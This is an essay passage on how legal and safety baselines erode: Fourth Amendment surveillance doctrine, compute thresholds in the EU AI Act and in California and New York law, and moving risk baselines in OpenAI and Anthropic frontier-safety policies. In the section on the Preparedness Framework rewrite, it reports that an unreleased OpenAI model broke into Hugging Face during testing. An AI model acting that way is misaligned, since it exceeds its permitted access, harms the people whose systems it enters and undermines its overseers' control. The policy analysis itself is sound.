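The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described a similar task in *Fidelity in Translation* (1993). A judge may have to change a legal rule to preserve what it protected, much as a translator changes the words of a text to preserve its meaning. In 1791, a rule against trespass protected most conversations at home, because an eavesdropper had to come close to hear them. Telephone calls could be intercepted from outside the house, but in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) the Supreme Court held that tapping a line there was not a search, since the agents had not trespassed. Lessig treats Justice Brandeis's dissent as a model of translation, and the Court adopted much the same view 39 years later in *Katz*.

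Lessig also described a case in which translation gives no clear answer. The government releases a program that enters every computer, looks for one stolen document, reports any copy it finds and otherwise deletes itself. Innocent people never notice it. In the eighteenth century, a search both disrupted people's lives and let officials look through their belongings, so nobody had to decide which of these the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. The program may be lawful if the amendment was meant to prevent disruption, but it is plainly unlawful if the amendment was meant to stop officials from looking without any suspicion. A judge has to choose between these readings, and would face the same choice if a language model read everyone's records and flagged a few people.

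### Seven years from search to ruling

Just Security points out that in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, about seven years passed between the search and the Supreme Court's decision. Police used geofence warrants heavily in the meantime. In July 2025, as the Court noted, Google moved location histories from its servers to users' own devices, where such warrants apparently cannot reach them. Google's decision thus protected its users from these warrants eleven months before the *Chatrie* ruling, though another company could decide to store more data centrally.

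Kerr thinks courts should usually wait until a technology and its uses have settled. A court that rules early may get the answer wrong, and the mistake can last a long time, as it did in *Olmstead*. The Supreme Court took this approach in 2010, when it avoided deciding how much privacy government employees can expect in messages sent on their employer's equipment. Justice Kennedy warned that judges risk error if they say too much before a technology's role in society is clear. Justice Scalia objected that changing times are "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty."

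Waiting is harder to justify for AI, because its abilities may keep changing for years. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that institutions could absorb earlier increases in what governments can learn about people, but that these increases now come too quickly. It describes today's corrections as "lagged, partial, and increasingly bypassed". Waiting also gives people time to get used to being watched, a process *Privacy Nicks* describes.

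### The good-faith exception

Courts usually remedy an unconstitutional search by excluding the evidence from trial. Since 1984, the Supreme Court has made an exception for officers who reasonably relied on a warrant, a statute or a precedent that later turned out to be invalid. The Court reasons that exclusion is meant to deter misconduct, so it isn't needed when officers followed the law as it then stood.

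Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court but later lost on this ground, and Okello Chatrie may too. Chatrie's trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence. On appeal, most of the seven judges who thought police had conducted a search also thought the exception applied. The Supreme Court left that question to the Fourth Circuit, and Justice Alito complained that the majority had written an advisory opinion. Justice Kagan answered that the 1984 decision had encouraged courts to settle the constitutional question first when doing so would guide police in future.

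The exception also gives police a reason to use new methods before courts rule on them. Suppose a department buys software that infers drug dealing from bank and phone records, which it can obtain under an old statute. It may lose convictions if it waits for a court to approve the method, but if it starts at once, it will probably keep the convictions it wins before a court rules against the method five years later. In Surden's terms, the expected legal penalty L is close to zero until the ruling, even if everyone suspects that the method is unconstitutional.

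*The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) measured how often courts use the exception. The study reviewed 5,531 cases from July 2015, July 2018 and July 2021, of which 1,161 addressed the substance of a Fourth Amendment motion to exclude evidence. Courts applied the exception in more than one in eight of these 1,161 cases. In nearly 30% of those rulings, they never decided whether the police had violated the Amendment. Courts therefore avoided the constitutional question in roughly 4% of the motions. The true effect is probably larger, because some defendants who expect to lose on good faith never file a motion.

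### What lower courts did with *Carpenter*

The good-faith exception matters much more just after the Supreme Court changes the law. Tokson (2021), in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*, analyzed all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* through March 2021. Of the 399 that applied it substantively to a search claim, courts resolved 144, or 36%, on good faith without deciding whether there had been a search. Most of these involved phone-location records that police had obtained without a warrant, the practice *Carpenter* had just declared unconstitutional. The share should fall as older cases are resolved, but it was still roughly 30% in 2020 and 2021.

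The study also has evidence against premise 4. Lower courts hardly ever criticized *Carpenter*. Of the 217 decisions that resolved whether police had conducted a search, only 29 applied a version of the third-party doctrine that arguably conflicted with *Carpenter*.

In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court stressed how cheap phone tracking is and accepted that high costs used to protect people. Lower courts applying the decision, however, discussed cost only occasionally, although it tended to influence the outcome when they did. They more often discussed how much data police had collected (116 decisions), how revealing it was (93) and whether the person had disclosed it voluntarily (61). *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (Tokson, 2022) describes these three factors as the emerging test.

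How AI affects this test depends on which factor a judge emphasizes. In one case, police hid a camera near a suspect's apartment door and recorded four short clips in six hours. A federal appeals court found no search, partly because the police had collected so little data. That reasoning protects people less as software can extract more from each clip. A judge who asks how revealing the data is can give people more protection as inference improves. Tokson also wants courts to consider cost more often, because it would give them a fairly simple way to deal with mass surveillance. The study ends five years before *Chatrie*, which may have changed how lower courts weigh these factors.

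### Surveillance that judges never hear about

Judges can adjust the rules only for methods they know about. In a 2026 article that Daniel Solove summarizes on TeachPrivacy, Tonja Jacobi and Elyse Ackermann argue that *Carpenter* has done little to guide or restrain covert mass surveillance other than phone tracking. Agencies use what the article calls shadow technologies for years before the public learns of them. To keep a tool secret, investigators find the same evidence again by other means and tell the court only about those means. For example, software might flag a car as a likely drug courier's, and officers might then stop it for a broken taillight and not mention the software to the judge.

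*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* describes a case in which a judge signed an arrest warrant without knowing that it relied on face-recognition software. The software had wrongly matched Randal Reid with a man who had stolen purses in Louisiana, a state Reid had never visited. The detective's warrant application mentioned only "a credible source", so the judge had no chance to ask how often the software made mistakes. Police in Georgia arrested Reid, who spent six days in jail. The paper also reports that some data brokers contractually forbid agencies to mention their data purchases in court.

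Tokson's figures therefore cover only surveillance that defendants discovered. Inference may be easier to hide than phone tracking, because police can run a model on records they already hold without sending an order to any company.

Jacobi and Ackermann's complaint about the lack of guidance may be weaker since *Chatrie* in June 2026. According to TeachPrivacy, Kerr considers the decision a "blockbuster" that casts doubt on many existing surveillance practices, whereas Just Security describes it as only a modest extension of *Carpenter*. But even a broad reading of *Chatrie* would not help defendants who never learn how police found them.

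### Courts or legislatures

Kerr would rather have legislatures make most of these adjustments, because they can write more flexible rules and revise them as technology changes. He also thinks an early court ruling discourages Congress from acting, since members may assume the courts have dealt with the problem. Alito took a similar view in *Jones*, writing that "the best solution to privacy concerns may be legislative" when technology changes dramatically. But Congress and most states had passed no law on GPS tracking by then, so he applied the *Katz* test and found a search.

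The Wiretap Act of 1968 is the best example of a successful statute. Congress passed it about six months after *Katz*. To listen to someone's calls, police must be investigating a crime the Act lists and have a judge's order based on probable cause. They must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it, and officers must try not to record irrelevant conversations. The Act's history supports Alito's confidence in legislation but counts against Kerr's worry about early rulings, because a ruling prompted Congress to act. The correction also came late. A 1934 statute had already restricted wiretapping, but the Justice Department read it as allowing taps if the results stayed within the government.

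Congress has tried and failed to restore lost protection for email. Under a 1986 statute, the government needed a warrant for the contents of emails that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but could get older ones more easily. Storage was expensive at the time, and lawmakers assumed that people had abandoned messages they left on a server for half a year. Storage then became so cheap that people kept everything, and most of a typical mailbox lost the stronger protection without any change in the law. The Email Privacy Act would have required a warrant regardless of an email's age. The House passed it 419 to 0 in 2016 and again in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

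A court had already supplied much of the missing protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails, even where the statute allows access without one. Large providers then began requiring warrants nationwide. But the agents had relied on the 1986 statute in good faith, so the court let prosecutors use Warshak's emails.

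*The Carpenter Chronicle*, a history of the dispute over phone tracking, concludes that courts and legislatures were both slow and ineffective, which allowed millions of searches that the Supreme Court later declared unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that state and federal legislatures have considered various proposals on the use of AI in law enforcement. Such proposals may not pass, as the bill on government data purchases showed.

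Local governments have sometimes moved faster, without an order from a court or legislature. Tokson writes that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew contracts for license-plate readers, after protests and reports that officers had used the systems to stalk women. But people can see a camera on a pole, and they are less likely to protest software they don't know their police department uses. Removing one city's cameras also leaves those in neighboring towns in place.

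### Replacing a physical cost with a legal one

Surden distinguishes barriers that someone built on purpose, such as a fence, from those that result from the current state of technology, such as the hours it takes to follow a car. Surden calls the second kind latent structural constraints and argues that people can depend on them as much as on legal rights. When a new technology threatens to remove such a constraint, lawmakers can decide whether to replace it with a legal one, which in the model means raising L as C falls.

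A warrant rule only roughly restores the protection that the high cost of surveillance once gave, because it screens out weakly supported cases rather than unimportant ones. It also restores little of the old cost. If an application takes six hours of an officer's time at $50 an hour, the warrant adds $300, which brings the cost of tracking a car by GPS for 28 days to $540.

| Investigation | Five-car pursuit | GPS with a warrant | Order on Wiretap Act terms |
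|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, strong evidence | Worth the cost | Allowed | Allowed if other methods won't do |
| Murder, only a hunch | Worth the cost | Refused | Refused |
| Shoplifting, strong evidence | Too expensive | Allowed | Refused |
| Shoplifting, only a hunch | Too expensive | Refused | Refused |

A warrant rule gives a murder suspect more protection than before if police have only a hunch about him, but it leaves a shoplifter with less. The Wiretap Act's terms come closer to restoring the shoplifter's old protection because they limit surveillance to listed crimes and make it nearly a last resort.

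Warrants can also limit how many people police watch, because each application takes time. At six hours each, separate applications for 10,000 drivers would take 60,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 officers. But if a language model drafts each application in a minute, the main obstacle is the time a magistrate takes to read it, and a busy magistrate may read quickly. A geofence warrant requires even less reading, since one application covers every phone in an area.

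Police who obtain records with a warrant are also free to infer whatever they can from them. In another 2026 article that TeachPrivacy summarizes, Susan Tanner proposes that courts treat AI-generated inferences about a person as that person's "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects from unreasonable searches. This would extend the amendment's protection to those inferences, but judges would have to explain why a model's conclusion about a suspect belongs to the suspect when a detective's conclusion from the same records does not.

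## AI laws triggered by training compute or by the most advanced models

Since 2023, governments have regulated the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Most of these laws define which models they cover by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that triggers the law. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would therefore keep about a thousand of these chips running at full speed for a year.

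Legislators use training computation as a proxy for danger, which nobody can test for until a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Computation is also a rough guide to ability, because researchers have found regular relationships (scaling laws) between the two. Since computation costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

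### The current laws

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above the threshold and to share their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order, but California and New York adopted the same threshold.

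The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 51*), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

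New York's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that others can build on) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an earlier version also required computing costs above $100 million, but the final one follows California's definition. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

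### More models cross a fixed threshold

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the European market whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and of a few others that had probably crossed that threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has since identified 33 public models above the threshold and 22 more that it could not rule out. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative.

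The count grows because developers keep spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Chip performance per dollar has also risen 49% a year since 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, cites a 2024 estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million. If performance per dollar keeps rising at Epoch's rate, the same training run would cost less than $3 million by the end of 2026. Because the threshold is a fixed number of operations and those operations keep getting cheaper, it applies to smaller and smaller companies without being amended.

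*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Such forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' own projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 models to 2,007. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If a unit of that size had to review 165 models, it would have more than four per employee and might give the most dangerous ones less attention than they need. California and New York have less of this problem because a start-up with little revenue has only the lighter duties, however much computation it buys.

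### The same ability with less computation

While spending pushes models over the threshold, better methods let developers reach a given ability below it. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C = C₀ / rᵗ,

where C₀ is the computation needed at the start. With a threefold fall each year, an ability that first took 10²⁵ operations needs 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three years.

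The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025, included later stages of training, and estimated a factor of 16 to 60. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho now guesses a factor of ten, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and fifty.

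| Yearly fall in computation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold (2024 paper) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

The last figure is less compute than a single A100 can perform in half a week. That is hard to believe for a model that once needed a thousand chips for a year, so the highest rates probably can't last that long.

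Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers seldom disclose how much computation they used, and models soon answer nearly every question on the standard tests correctly, so few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. Ho also cites experiments in which a newer model design's advantage over an older one grew from 6-fold in small training runs to 26-fold in runs thirty times as large. If this pattern holds generally, part of the measured progress is available only to companies that already train at large scale, and small developers will catch up more slowly than the table implies.

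Even at the cautious rate of threefold progress a year, 10²⁵ operations in 2026 achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 2023. That is about thirteen times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of that year. A developer can now stay just under the European threshold and still build a model much stronger than those legislators had in mind. The European rules also have a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose only above 10²³ operations. The compute needed for an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would fall below that number after about four years at the threefold rate, and after two at Ho's best guess.

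As with the quantity test for location data, the number in the rule stays the same, but people can do more without reaching it.

### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Distillation speeds this up by training a small model to imitate a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability without repeating the large model's training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, according to Ho's article. At that ratio, a company could use 3 × 10²³ operations to copy most of the capabilities of a model trained with 10²⁵.

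European guidelines partly deal with this by counting the computation behind the original model toward a distilled model's total (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). New York's original bill also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the definition the state later took from California has no such clause. Counting the original model's computation also requires knowing how much was used, and a company that distills a competitor's model may not know.

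Distillation may help explain why developers with far less computing power stay close to the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

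A developer can also improve a model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and that regulators could leave the extra computation out of the count because it was usually about 1% of the total. That advice is now outdated. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on training a smaller model further after pre-training. If Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.5 is right, both models fell short of the American threshold. But such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put GPT-4.5 over it.

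Finally, a user can get better answers by having a model do more computation on each question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or producing a hundred answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation per question might not be able to use most of it, but some newer systems kept improving as their computation increased 10,000-fold.

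*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, finds that no current law counts the computation a model uses to produce answers. Counting it would be hard because the same model would be above a threshold for a laboratory that runs it all night and below it for a student who wants an answer in two seconds. Erben and colleagues would leave this computation out of rules for developers, since users mostly choose how much to use, and count it only when a developer uses methods that rely on it during training.

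A model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations can still fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. California and New York define a frontier model by computation alone, so a model below 10²⁶ operations does not qualify, regardless of its capabilities.

### A standard that rises with the best models

The AI Act's 10²⁵ figure is only a shortcut for the underlying test, which is whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), a model has them if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition gives no date, and Heim and Koessler infer that it means the most advanced models at any given time, because legislators would have said so if they had meant the models of 2024. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) has the same interpretation,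 describing the class as models that are among the most advanced "at that point in time".

A model can therefore drop out of the class without changing. Suppose a company releases a model that is as good as any in the world and can talk a novice through breaking into a hospital's computers. The top score on Epoch's index of model ability, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the company's model would be about eight points behind after seven months, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It might no longer match the most advanced models, but it could still help the novice carry out the same attack.

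The company's duties would not end automatically. If its training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations, the presumption would still apply, and the company would have to persuade the Commission that the presumption no longer fits its model. But once competitors had better models, the company would have an argument that it did not have at release. Of the AI laws covered here, this one comes closest to premise 3, because its test depends on what is currently feasible and can stop covering a model as more becomes feasible. The "general public use" condition for thermal imagers in *Kyllo* has the same weakness.

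There are good reasons to concentrate on the newest models. Nobody has seen what they can do, so regulators learn most from examining them. Society may also adapt to older models, as the Commission points out. Last year's model needs less supervision if, for example, hospitals have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. But the test in Article 3(64) depends on whether someone has built a better model, not on whether society has adapted, and a better model could appear a week after the first one comes out.

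### The case for and against a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that a company whose model crosses the threshold should notify the regulator and test the model, and that the test results should determine which safety measures it needs. Developers of harmless models that cross the threshold would have to do some paperwork and testing, which is tolerable if the filter catches most of the dangerous models. Testing a model's abilities measures danger more directly, but it happens too late to serve as the first filter because the model has to be trained first. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise concludes that laws use these thresholds mainly because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

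The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. Erben and colleagues summarize her as arguing that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ operations has a clear scientific basis, and that any fixed number will soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique overlooked the limited role they give the threshold, which is to filter models for further testing. This answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger, since a filter can be crude. It answers the complaint about small models less fully, because a dangerous model below the threshold would not be selected for testing.

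Erben and colleagues accept that the link between computation and ability has weakened. They would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a particular level of ability. To do this, they recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations and reviewing it twice a year.

The right threshold depends heavily on the legislators' aim. Suppose they start at 10²⁵ and update it after three years. To keep covering the same ability, if the compute needed for it falls threefold a year, they would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²³. To keep the same distance from the largest training runs, which grow fivefold a year, they would have to raise it to about 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times higher. Leaving the threshold at 10²⁵ achieves neither aim, and legislators who tie it to the largest runs deliberately stop covering older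 abilities. Even the increase to 10²⁶ may already be too small for Erben and colleagues' purpose, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027.

Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate dangerous models outside the top group. But Article 51 allows this only for a model with capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, and the bar for high-impact capabilities also rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission could use the word "impact" to designate an older model with a hundred million users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a companion study, proposes counting users because harms such as bias depend on how widely people use a model, not on whether it is the most advanced.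 An older model that helps a few hundred criminals would have neither leading capabilities nor many users, so it would be the hardest to designate.

The Commission had not changed the threshold by the summer of 2026, although its website describes the number as "currently under review". According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed that review as a priority for the year and work on the criteria for systemic risk as a task that could wait. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but received no commitment. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would give the Commission's 36 evaluators fewer models to examine. It would also end the presumption for most of the 33 models on Epoch's list, including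 GPT-4, even if no one had learned to defend against their capabilities.

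## Risk measured against existing tools

A compute threshold only selects models for examination. The examiner then has to decide how dangerous a model is, often by comparing what people can do with it to what they could already do without it. The difference is the model's marginal risk.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) developed this idea for open models, which anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. Suppose a model explains how to pick a common lock, as dozens of online videos already do. Banning the model would prevent few burglaries, because a burglar could watch a video, but would take the model away from everyone who uses it for something else. A rule that counts only the added harm avoids such a ban.

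*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the analysis:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defenses against it.
4. Show how much risk the open model adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse. They thought researchers disagreed about open models partly because each study had covered only some of the steps needed to assess that risk. For example, a study might show that a model will describe how to grow a dangerous virus, without checking whether a textbook does too.

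### How small increases add up

For a single decision, the argument for marginal risk is hard to fault. The trouble starts when a regulator makes the same comparison again and again, and each approved model becomes one of the existing tools for the next. If every release raises the risk by a fraction g, then after n releases it is

R = R₀ (1 + g)ⁿ,

where R₀ is the risk at the start. Suppose the regulator blocks any model that adds more than 15% and each new model adds 10%.

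| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 10% | 21% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

All ten models pass, and together they raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level. If the regulator had kept the original baseline, the second model would have failed. Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb for tracking had the same flaw, because it compared each technique only with the one before it.

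The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If better defenses cut the risk by 10% between releases, ten releases would leave it about 10% lower than at the start. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defenses improve. So the example shows only that a regulator who looks at one step at a time could not tell whether risk was growing.

Counting closed models as part of the baseline can make the problem worse. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Someone who releases an open model with the same ability could argue that it adds little to what Astra can do, even though OpenAI can monitor how people use Astra and refuse requests, while anyone who downloads the open model can remove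 its safeguards. The fair comparison is with what an attacker could get Astra to do despite OpenAI's monitoring and refusals.

### OpenAI's baselines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It gives special attention to a type of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not currently cause it with existing tools and without the most advanced AI. Its example of existing tools is those "available as of 2021", which excludes AI chatbots because that was before ChatGPT. But the date is only an example, and the definition uses the word "currently", so someone could argue in 2028 that a model from 2026 was no longer among the most advanced and had become an existing tool.

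The framework's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a stricter, fixed baseline date. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would give. If ten successive models each help novices slightly more than the last, OpenAI has to compare the tenth with the 2021 tools, not with the ninth model.

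OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold does not specify a baseline date. A model reaches the High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Read literally, the first model to remove a bottleneck would qualify, but a second model with the same abilities would not, because the bottleneck would already be gone. OpenAI would probably reject this reading, since the examples describe what a model can do. But what counts as "reasonably hardened" will change as companies improve their security. That may be sensible, because an attack that works only against 2025 defenses does less harm once everyone has better ones.

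A threshold tied to a fixed date also determines only whether a model needs safeguards. OpenAI's internal advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether those safeguards are good enough, and this includes other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A model can therefore count as dangerous by the 2021 standard but require weaker safeguards than it otherwise would because a competitor's model is already on the market.

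### When a competitor goes first

A separate clause in the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to back up that claim.

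Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and those on a competitor's equally capable model stop 60%. Anyone OpenAI refused could go to the competitor, so OpenAI might conclude that weakening its safeguards to stop only 61% would add little risk. If another company then released a model that stopped only 40%, OpenAI could use the same reasoning to go down to 41%.

Two companies with this clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. Their standards would fall to just above those of the least careful developer, and would fall again if an even less careful one appeared. The condition about overall risk could stop the decline sooner, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and it does so after the competitor has already increased the risk.

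Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the ground that the company would add little risk in such a case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy also included a promise to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

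A company can change any baseline in its voluntary policy by rewriting the policy. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fit the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described separate guidelines for training runs, which the company had not yet turned into a framework.

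### Baselines in Californian and European rules

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It excludes risks from information that a model provides if the public can get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Because foundation models don't count as sources, a developer cannot defend a model by pointing out that last year's model gave the same answer, which prevents the most direct way for the standard to weaken.

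But the other sources can change. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, the next developer can cite the website. SB 53's baseline therefore moves as models add text to the public web, though more slowly than a baseline that includes the models themselves.

How much the exclusion covers depends on what counts as much the same form. A model might assemble a dangerous procedure from forty papers, each in a public library. In *Reporters Committee*, the Supreme Court saw a vast difference between scattered court records and a summary of them. By the same reasoning, the forty papers do not contain the procedure in much the same form, so the exclusion should not apply. A developer who read the exclusion more broadly would leave the work of finding and combining the papers out of the measured risk, and that work is probably where AI makes the most difference.

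Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, a company can do less testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. This saves work on minor updates. But if the company kept using the newest accepted model as the reference, small differences could add up, as in the example of ten releases. Fully assessing each new reference model would prevent this, provided the standard for acceptable risk did not also move.

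OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both sets of rules, combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. A model is in the lowest tier for biological and chemical weapons if it offers "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, with no date given. It is in the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The two baselines were close when AI chatbots were new, but the gap grows every year as search engines get better at answering questions. A model could eventually fit both descriptions if it were hardly better than a search engine of 2028 but much better than one of 2021.

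| Rule | What the model is compared with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "net new" criterion | Existing tools, with 2021 as an example | It could |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Existing bottlenecks and reasonably hardened targets | Yes |
| OpenAI, competitor clause | Competitors' models and safeguards | Yes |
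| SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models | Slowly |
| EU Code of Practice | A model already accepted as safe | It could |

Premise 3, that a standard weakens as more becomes feasible, therefore holds for only some of these rules, even within one company's policy.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described the threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this wording was ambiguous, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could refer either to how fast models improve or to how productive researchers are.

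The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

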